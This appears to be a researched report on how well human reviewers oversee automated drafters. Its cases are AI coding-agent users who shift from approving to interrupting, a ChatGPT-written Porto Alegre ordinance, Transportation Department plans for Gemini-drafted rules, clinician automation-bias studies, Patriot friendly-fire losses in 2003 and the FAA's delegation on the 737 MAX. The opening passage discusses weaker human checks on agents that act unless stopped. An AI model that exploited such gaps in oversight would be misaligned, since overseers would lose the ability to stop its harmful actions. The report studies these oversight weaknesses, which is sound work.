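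Anthropic explains that experienced users both approve more and interrupt more because their strategy has changed. New users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to step in later, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong. This could well be better oversight, because a person who no longer answers dozens of trivial questions has more attention for the few moments that matter, and may understand more from watching the whole task than from seeing one command at a time.

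The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and points out that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rates are also per turn, and if experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn contains more actions that could go wrong. If their turns were twice as long as a beginner's, nine interruptions per 100 turns would be equivalent to 4.5 per 100 beginner-length turns, slightly fewer than the beginner's five. The figures also do not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

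Switching from approving to interrupting also reverses the default, so an agent now continues instead of stopping when its user looks away. Interrupting works well for a mistake that takes ten minutes to develop and that the user can undo, but it can't stop a command that deletes a database in a second. Users who switch may therefore supervise ordinary work better but be less able to stop a sudden disaster.

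### A city law written by ChatGPT

Councillors in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people, passed a law in 2023 without knowing that a chatbot had drafted it, even though more people usually review a public rule than a command on a programmer's screen. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city's water department from charging property owners for a new meter when a thief took the old one. According to an Associated Press story on Fox News, he did not tell his 35 colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, and the council approved it unanimously. He told the public only after the mayor had signed it.

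Rosário's office submitted the bill unchanged, as the story also says, but the law differs from ChatGPT's text. A document from the Porto Alegre City Council sets that text beside the revised version. ChatGPT had hit its length limit partway through the bill's justification. The council's drafting staff noticed, and Rosário's office went back to ChatGPT for a complete one. The staff then corrected the language, turned the eight articles into an amendment of the city's 1987 water code, and removed an article that would have let the water department add rules of its own. They did not change the new justification.

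The next reviewers considered only whether the bill was lawful. Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), the opinion of the council's lawyer, expressly leaves the merits to the councillors. It mentions that the water user is normally responsible for the meter, but finds that a law can transfer that responsibility to the city. The constitution and justice committee also considered only legal questions. Porto Alegre City Council's *Parecer CCJ* (2023) records a vote of seven to none in favour, with Rosário among the seven.

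At least one idea in the bill came from ChatGPT, which suggested that if the department took more than 30 days to replace a stolen meter, the owner should not have to pay water bills for the time without one. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Rosário told a Brazilian news outlet he thought it was a good idea and kept it. The enacted law, City of Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023), includes a version of it.

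The councillors could read the whole bill but did not know that an AI system had written it. Rosário told the Associated Press that if he had revealed this, the bill would not even have reached a vote, and that it would have been unfair to the public to risk losing a good measure for that reason. He has a point, since a rule about water meters has the same effects whoever writes it. But knowing the drafter helps a reviewer decide how closely to read and which mistakes to look for. Councillors who assume that a colleague has thought about every clause may check less than they would if they knew he had typed a 49-word request.

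The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, at first called the bill a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws could follow. He changed his mind within days because he had concluded that AI drafting would be a trend. No Brazilian law prohibited it. The ordinance appears to still be in force, since a later amendment to the water code, City of Porto Alegre's *LC 1002*, changes only other articles.

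Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, openly used ChatGPT to help write a bill about AI in 2023, and said it provided about 70 percent of what he needed. He wanted AI-written legislation to carry a watermark. His bill had not come to a vote by the time the Porto Alegre story broke, so it does not show whether legislators would be less willing to support a proposal because a chatbot helped write it.

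### Plans for AI-drafted transport regulations

The US Department of Transportation has considered using AI to write much more consequential rules, including ones that govern aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica reported on the plan in January 2026, drawing on internal records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini model could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Employees would do the rest, which one of them understood to mean proofreading.

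The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first version. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." By then the department had used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration but had not yet published it.

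Staff at the department are the first reviewers of such a draft, and the plan could weaken their position. Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that legal and policy experts usually write these rules. They risk losing that skill if they only proofread. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. A staff member who wants to hold up a draft for a month also has little standing if the whole process is supposed to take 30 days.

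Some errors would be easy to see. When the presenter asked Gemini for a sample proposal, one employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Others were more worried about mistakes that only someone familiar with existing statutes, regulations and court decisions would notice. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

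A finished draft goes next to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important federal rules. The department then normally publishes the proposal for public comment, and opponents can challenge the final rule in court. Judges are independent of the department and can require it to show the reasoning behind its decision. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI will make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions connected with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Courts are a strong check in this respect, but they act only when somebody sues, and a dangerous rule could be in force for some time before a judge stops it.

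It is less clear what these outside reviewers will know about how a rule was written. The Democracy Forward Foundation, which campaigns for open government, has sued four other federal bodies, including the White House budget office, alleging that they failed to answer its requests for records on the use of AI in rulemaking (Mintz, 2025). The Department of Transportation has since adopted a general policy on its employees' use of AI, dated 26 August (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). Such a policy can set conditions for using Gemini, but the public cannot learn from it which paragraphs of a proposed rule Gemini wrote.

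None of these reports identifies an AI-drafted regulation that a reviewer refused. The closest case was in Porto Alegre, where the drafting staff returned a justification that stopped mid-sentence. Anyone who read to the end could have caught that mistake, and there is no sign that the ordinance itself was bad.

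## Doctors after routine AI use, and which skills fade

The transport department's staff may lose the ability to write a regulation if they only proofread, but nobody has measured this. Doctors are easier to test, because a laboratory or a panel of experts can usually establish the right answer. Researchers have studied how well doctors work alone after getting used to AI, and how well they resist wrong AI advice. A veto depends more directly on resisting wrong advice, although the best-known study is about working alone.

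### Fewer growths found in Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Clinics use it to measure quality because higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems can analyze the camera's video and mark possible growths.

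Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

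The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true fall could be quite small or nearly twice as large.

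Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between endoscopists, which gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Before AI, the odds of finding an adenoma were 226/569, or about 0.40, which is the number of examinations that found one divided by the number that did not. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.27, which corresponds to a detection rate of 21.5 percent, so the adjustment made little difference to the result.

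The endoscopists do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate in both periods, and found six cancers before AI and eight after, but these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

### What else could explain the fall

A before-and-after comparison reflects everything that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. For more than a third of them, the researchers did not know the reason for the examination.

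The results from days with AI add to this doubt. On those days the endoscopists found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of examinations, more than on days without AI but less than before they began using the system. If AI had only weakened their unaided work, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the rate before its introduction. Perhaps the system did not fully make up for their reduced effort. But patients with fewer adenomas, or a heavier workload, would lower the rates both with and without AI.

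The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The two centres that started with the highest rates fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

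Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The endoscopists still performed at least 648 examinations without AI in the later period, only about a fifth fewer than before, and three months is short compared with a career of 28 years. If AI did cause the fall, it probably affected how hard they looked more than what they could recognise, which would be a lapse of attention and only loosely a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

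The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. Levartovsky and Kopylov pointed to an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the bowel wall when AI was helping, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. They also worried about sessile serrated lesions, flatter growths that the Polish study left out of its detection rate. In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who practise one part of a task less may be shifting their attention to other parts. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when AI is absent or misleading.

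In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that serrated lesions might show a larger effect. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, had also urged caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), because factors other than AI could explain the result.

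### Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. That trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, because this measure does not require a laboratory result.

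The six experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced ones, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. But the statistical uncertainty is considerable, and the experienced group's results are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

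The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. That fits both results, but the Norwegian trial did not test anyone without AI during the middle phase, so it can't show that skills declined and then recovered.

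The setup in a Japanese study led by Taishi Okumura is closer to the Polish one, because the hospital installed AI in only half of its examination rooms. The study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covers 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and reports no decline in detection without AI. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates continued to improve. However, ordinary learning over three years could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that otherwise welcomes the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

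In the Japanese results, endoscopists working without AI found more of the larger adenomas than those working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. That would be a problem of attention while the AI is on, and better unaided skills would not prevent it.

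The three studies make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists seem less likely than the Polish result alone did. They do not rule out a temporary loss among people who switch between working with and without AI.

### Working alone and overruling a wrong answer

None of the colonoscopy studies measured whether a doctor can overrule a wrong AI. An endoscopist working without AI has to find growths unprompted, while a veto holder has to notice what is wrong with someone else's answer. A doctor who has become slightly worse at finding growths could still reject an AI's mark on healthy tissue, and a doctor who has lost no skill could accept it. Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice test something closer to a veto.

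*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations were unaltered for half of the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the others. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

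The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The 28-point gap is between doctors who got bad advice and doctors who got ChatGPT's ordinary advice on the same cases, which was presumably useful. It doesn't show how far bad advice lowered doctors' scores below what they would have achieved alone. A doctor who recognised and ignored every planted error would have had to solve those three cases unaided, and might still have scored lower than the comparison group, so deference explains only part of the gap.

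*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a Spanish simulation study, has a better comparison for this purpose. Thirteen family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 percent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 percent if not, so doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and one of the authors is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

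The most direct test of overruling an AI system comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 instances, the doctor's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of these, or 64.6 percent.

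Their resistance depended on the sources. When doctors thought that none of the sources supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 instances. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The mistakes were the system's own, not planted, and a mistake that comes with a plausible source may also be harder to recognise, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Still, the doctors had just shown that they knew enough to answer correctly. An office that receives draft 401 with a well-referenced explanatory note has a harder task, because it sees the drafter's answer before forming its own.

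Outside warnings about an AI's reliability seem to help doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, again with planted errors in three. Some of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had the same training, so the gain came from better information. It would presumably shrink if the other models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

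### How much experience protects

Experience makes people harder to mislead, but not by enough to rely on. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign breast X-rays to standard categories, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and wrong ones appeared only later. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that all three experience groups chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 19.8 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. After a run of only ten good suggestions, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was bad.

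Wrong AI feedback also affected students more in a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. It lowered their accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points among all participants.

Clinicians who distrust an AI recommendation do not reliably refuse it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, who relied little on AI when classifying images. The dermatologists were specialists doing familiar work, which may be why they trusted themselves more.

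If experience protects people, it matters how the next generation gets it. The very experienced radiologists learned to read breast X-rays before AI could do it for them, and their successors may not. Early evidence from colonoscopy is mildly encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures. However, the study included only six endoscopists and measured their performance in examinations, not their resistance to bad advice.

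### Which skills fade without practice

Medical AI is too new for long-term studies of what people forget, but psychologists have studied skill loss for more than a century. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people perform a task after a break from practising it. Performance hardly changed immediately after training, but it was about 1.4 standard deviations lower after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that break performed worse than about 92 percent of people had before it.

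Arthur and colleagues also found that people retained physical tasks better than mental ones, and tasks where speed matters better than those where accuracy matters. Checking a draft rule is a mental task that requires accuracy, so it is the kind of skill that fades faster. But people in such experiments have typically learned a task recently and then stop doing it altogether. An official with 20 years of experience who still reads drafts every week should lose less skill, so the 1.4 figure is a poor guide to that official's loss.

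Airline pilots are a closer match, because they are experienced professionals who spend most of a flight supervising automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

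A veto holder's work resembles the tasks that the pilots did badly. The ministry's office needs to know how the new annex fits with the existing rules and to recognise when something in it is wrong, not to type a dispensing rule quickly. Such losses are easy to overlook, because a pilot who still lands smoothly, or an official who still writes fluent comments, appears to have kept the whole skill.

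Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the mental tasks. Supervision may therefore preserve judgment if the supervisor keeps following what the machine does and why. But this is a correlation among 16 pilots, and the experiment didn't measure their skills before they began using automation, so some may never have been good at these tasks.

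Manual skill can evidently fade as well as judgment, at least when the task demands precision. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann as evidence that too much automation weakens manual flying. In that study, long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings and so get less practice, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots.

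### How quickly practice brings a skill back

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and timing how long he took to relearn them. He saved about a third of the original time after a day and about a fifth after a month. Such syllables are an extreme case because they are unconnected to anything else a person knows. At the other extreme, Edwin Fleishman and James Parker reported in 1962 that people who had practised a complicated tracking task with aircraft-like controls lost little skill over breaks of up to two years and regained it early in retraining.

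Reviewing draft rules probably falls between these, and nobody seems to have measured where. Suppose an official took six months, or about 125 working days, to learn how to write dispensing rules. If relearning takes a fifth as long, the official needs 25 working days. Even if it takes a twentieth as long, which would be very fast, the official needs about six days, and the office has one day to deal with draft 401.

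A crisis is also a bad time to practise. Learners improve by attempting many cases and finding out which ones they got wrong. A radiologist can do this with old scans from patients whose outcomes are already known. An official facing an emergency draft has only one case, and learns whether the decision was right only after approving or refusing the draft.

Attention can recover much sooner than skill. If the Polish endoscopists had merely stopped looking as hard, a warning might have improved their next examination. Similarly, if a colleague said something was wrong with draft 401, the whole office could be reading it closely within the hour. Close reading would be enough to find a flaw that any careful reader could see, but not to check a cross-reference that makes sense only to someone who remembers how the dosage rules fit together. If nobody in the office remembers, the best option that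 day may be to find an outsider who still writes such rules by hand, or to hold the draft because the office cannot tell whether it is safe.

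## Patriot missile crews in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot batteries had about a minute, and sometimes less, to decide whether to shoot at something their computer had identified as an incoming missile. The health ministry's office, by comparison, has a day to deal with draft 401. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself. The computer corresponds to the drafter, its proposal is to fire, and the crew holds the veto.

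### From approving to interrupting

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Army air defences for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two ways of running the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In both modes, the crew can still abort a missile in flight.

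Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaken identity was much less likely than in the crowded airspace that Patriot defends. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after this apparent success, even though outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automated air defences, but he failed to persuade the developers he approached. The Army then shortened operators' training and staffed crews with less experienced people.

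### Two aircraft and a radar

In 2003, commanders assigned Patriot to defend against ballistic missiles, not aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. On 22 March (early on 23 March local time), a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification request and got no reply. The crew then fired, as their rules allowed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says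 Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules, and found no negligence.

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery* reported. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, an official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). The crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, so nobody was in place to correct its mistake, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Other pilots who found a Patriot radar locked on to them radioed airborne control planes to have someone break the lock, according to the historian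 Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode, but no missile could be fired until someone switched its launcher back to ready. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. They were trying to restore human judgment during the war, and the order did reverse the default, so a battery would now hold its fire if nobody acted.

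On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, interference caused a Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the Patriot missile neared its target, it switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit one of the F/A-18s. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

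### Why the second look failed

Under the standby order, returning a launcher to ready prepared it to fire, but with the computer on automatic, it also gave permission to fire. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, a first battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which made the same error. A second battery, closer to the front, then also identified a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. On this account, the order to fire was deliberate. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT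 on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier report on the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, also described the aircraft as misclassified and did not mention a false track.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the public evidence does not settle which is right. If Central Command's account is right, people did take a second look, but the second report was hardly an independent check. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the same thing may have misled both.

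Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have separated preparing to fire from firing. But Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles, which the batteries were there to stop. The commanders may have chosen standby because it seemed to keep the speed of automatic mode while adding a human check.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery now needed specific permission for each shot. Hawley says this effectively made Patriot unusable, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, so the restriction prevented further mistakes. Luckily, there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so nobody learned how much damage the restriction would have allowed.

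### What the crews could not see

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British board of inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had that wider picture.

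Electronic identification also failed at both ends. The Tornado did not respond to the encrypted request, probably because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning. All coalition aircraft used a simpler, unencrypted code as well, but the battery had not loaded it. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But it may not have been decisive, because there is no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any identification request during its mission.

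A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found the same weaknesses across the war. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the links meant to combine data from different sensors did not exist. The task force wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

The task force also contrasted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 flights, but they were 18 percent of the 11 engagements that US crews made, according to Hawley. The other nine were all against ballistic missiles, so the only supposed anti-radiation missile a US crew engaged was the Tornado. Success against ballistic missiles was no evidence that the computer could recognise an anti-radiation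 missile.

Nobody could have known these totals in March, but planners knew that friendly aircraft would greatly outnumber enemy missiles. They could have told crews to expect false alarms, or narrowed the computer's criteria. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the British board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

### Training to trust the computer

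The board found that the crew had completed their training, but that it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The US Army's board, which Hawley quotes, criticised the training for its "rote drills" and thought the crews' standard was too low for such a lethal system. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the operators' courses did not cover this.

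An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive described some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft as "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. But the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced people, so many operators had probably never learned these skills, rather than losing them through disuse like the airline pilots in the simulator. A short refresher would not have been enough for these operators.

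Crews had the formal right not to fire, but the Army's culture discouraged them from using it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley argues that both crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. But Central Command's inquiry into the F/A-18 loss found that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary gave no details.

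### How much a minute allows

According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Tornado crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. They may have measured from different points. The British figure probably deserves more weight because the board of inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, and focused on this one event.

The crew could not have investigated in a minute, but they might have been able to wait. The board found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew that knew this could have held fire for part of the minute and watched, which might have been impossible with only ten seconds.

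Waiting would have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming. Such a missile aims at the radar, however, and the one that the F-16 fired two days later hurt nobody. That was lucky and does not show that these weapons are harmless, and a battery without a radar can't protect troops from ballistic missiles. Still, the likely loss from waiting may have been a radar, while firing at a friendly aircraft was almost certain to kill someone. Their training to engage early gave crews no reason to make this comparison.

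The time limit therefore does not fully explain the Tornado's loss. Lack of information seems to have mattered most, and training made the crew less likely to use the time they had. In the F/A-18 case, at least on Hawley's account, the decisive problem was that the tactical director did not know what his own equipment would do. He could have learned this before the war, and extra time would have helped only if he had used it to check the mode.

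The crew had one more chance to stop the second shootdown after launching the missile. The Army's board thought the evidence available at the time was enough to justify aborting the missile, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Even skilled crews may be unable to reliably supervise a system that defends against ballistic missiles. Hawley does not think people can do it for long, because they have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens and then understand a complicated situation at once. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Because crews have so little time, people have to make many of the useful judgments earlier, when they choose the computer's criteria, load the identification codes and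 plan aircraft routes. After the Tornado inquiry, for example, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an identification check of every aircraft after take-off. If an aircraft does not answer, a controller can warn the pilot long before a Patriot crew has to make a decision.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board task force wanted operators to have more control over firing, even though it judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot had intercepted eight of nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. According to Hawley, the task force's classified report also recommended training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". These would work much like the planted errors that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend for other reviewers.

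Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved people out of the job before they became truly proficient. In 2017 the Air Force still held authority over any Patriot shot.

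The first major test of these reforms went badly. The Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried a larger command post, so that two people in a van would no longer make firing decisions alone. Hawley, whose team evaluated the test, reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance, so the result reflects the training as much as the new design.

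Later tests found the same weakness. In fiscal year 2010, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In its 2013 report, DOT&E said training was still inadequate for complex engagements and noted that the Army had transferred many experienced operators out of the test unit just before testing. It repeated the finding about training in 2017. In its 2018 report on software meant to reduce false tracks and improve identification, DOT&E rated the system's effectiveness as comparable to or better than the previous version's, but noted "long-standing shortfalls" in training and new problems in how people and the system worked together.

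There is good evidence that the training problem lasted at least 15 years, but no public measure of whether crews have become better at refusing a bad shot. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes reports that blame a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a ground-based battery, so the incident doesn't show whether missile crews have improved.

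## The US aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before it can carry passengers. It had years to examine the Boeing 737 MAX, while Patriot crews had about a minute to question their computer's output. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 without fully understanding a piece of flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. Boeing drafted the design and the FAA could veto it, but by then Boeing's own employees were doing most of the FAA's checking.

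### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Other countries' aviation authorities do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers usually know its products best. Dostert, an FAA engineer, describes the older American system in *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*. Under that system, Boeing nominated an engineer, and FAA specialists assessed the nominee's competence and ethics before deciding how much that person could approve. The engineer could then speak to the specialists directly.

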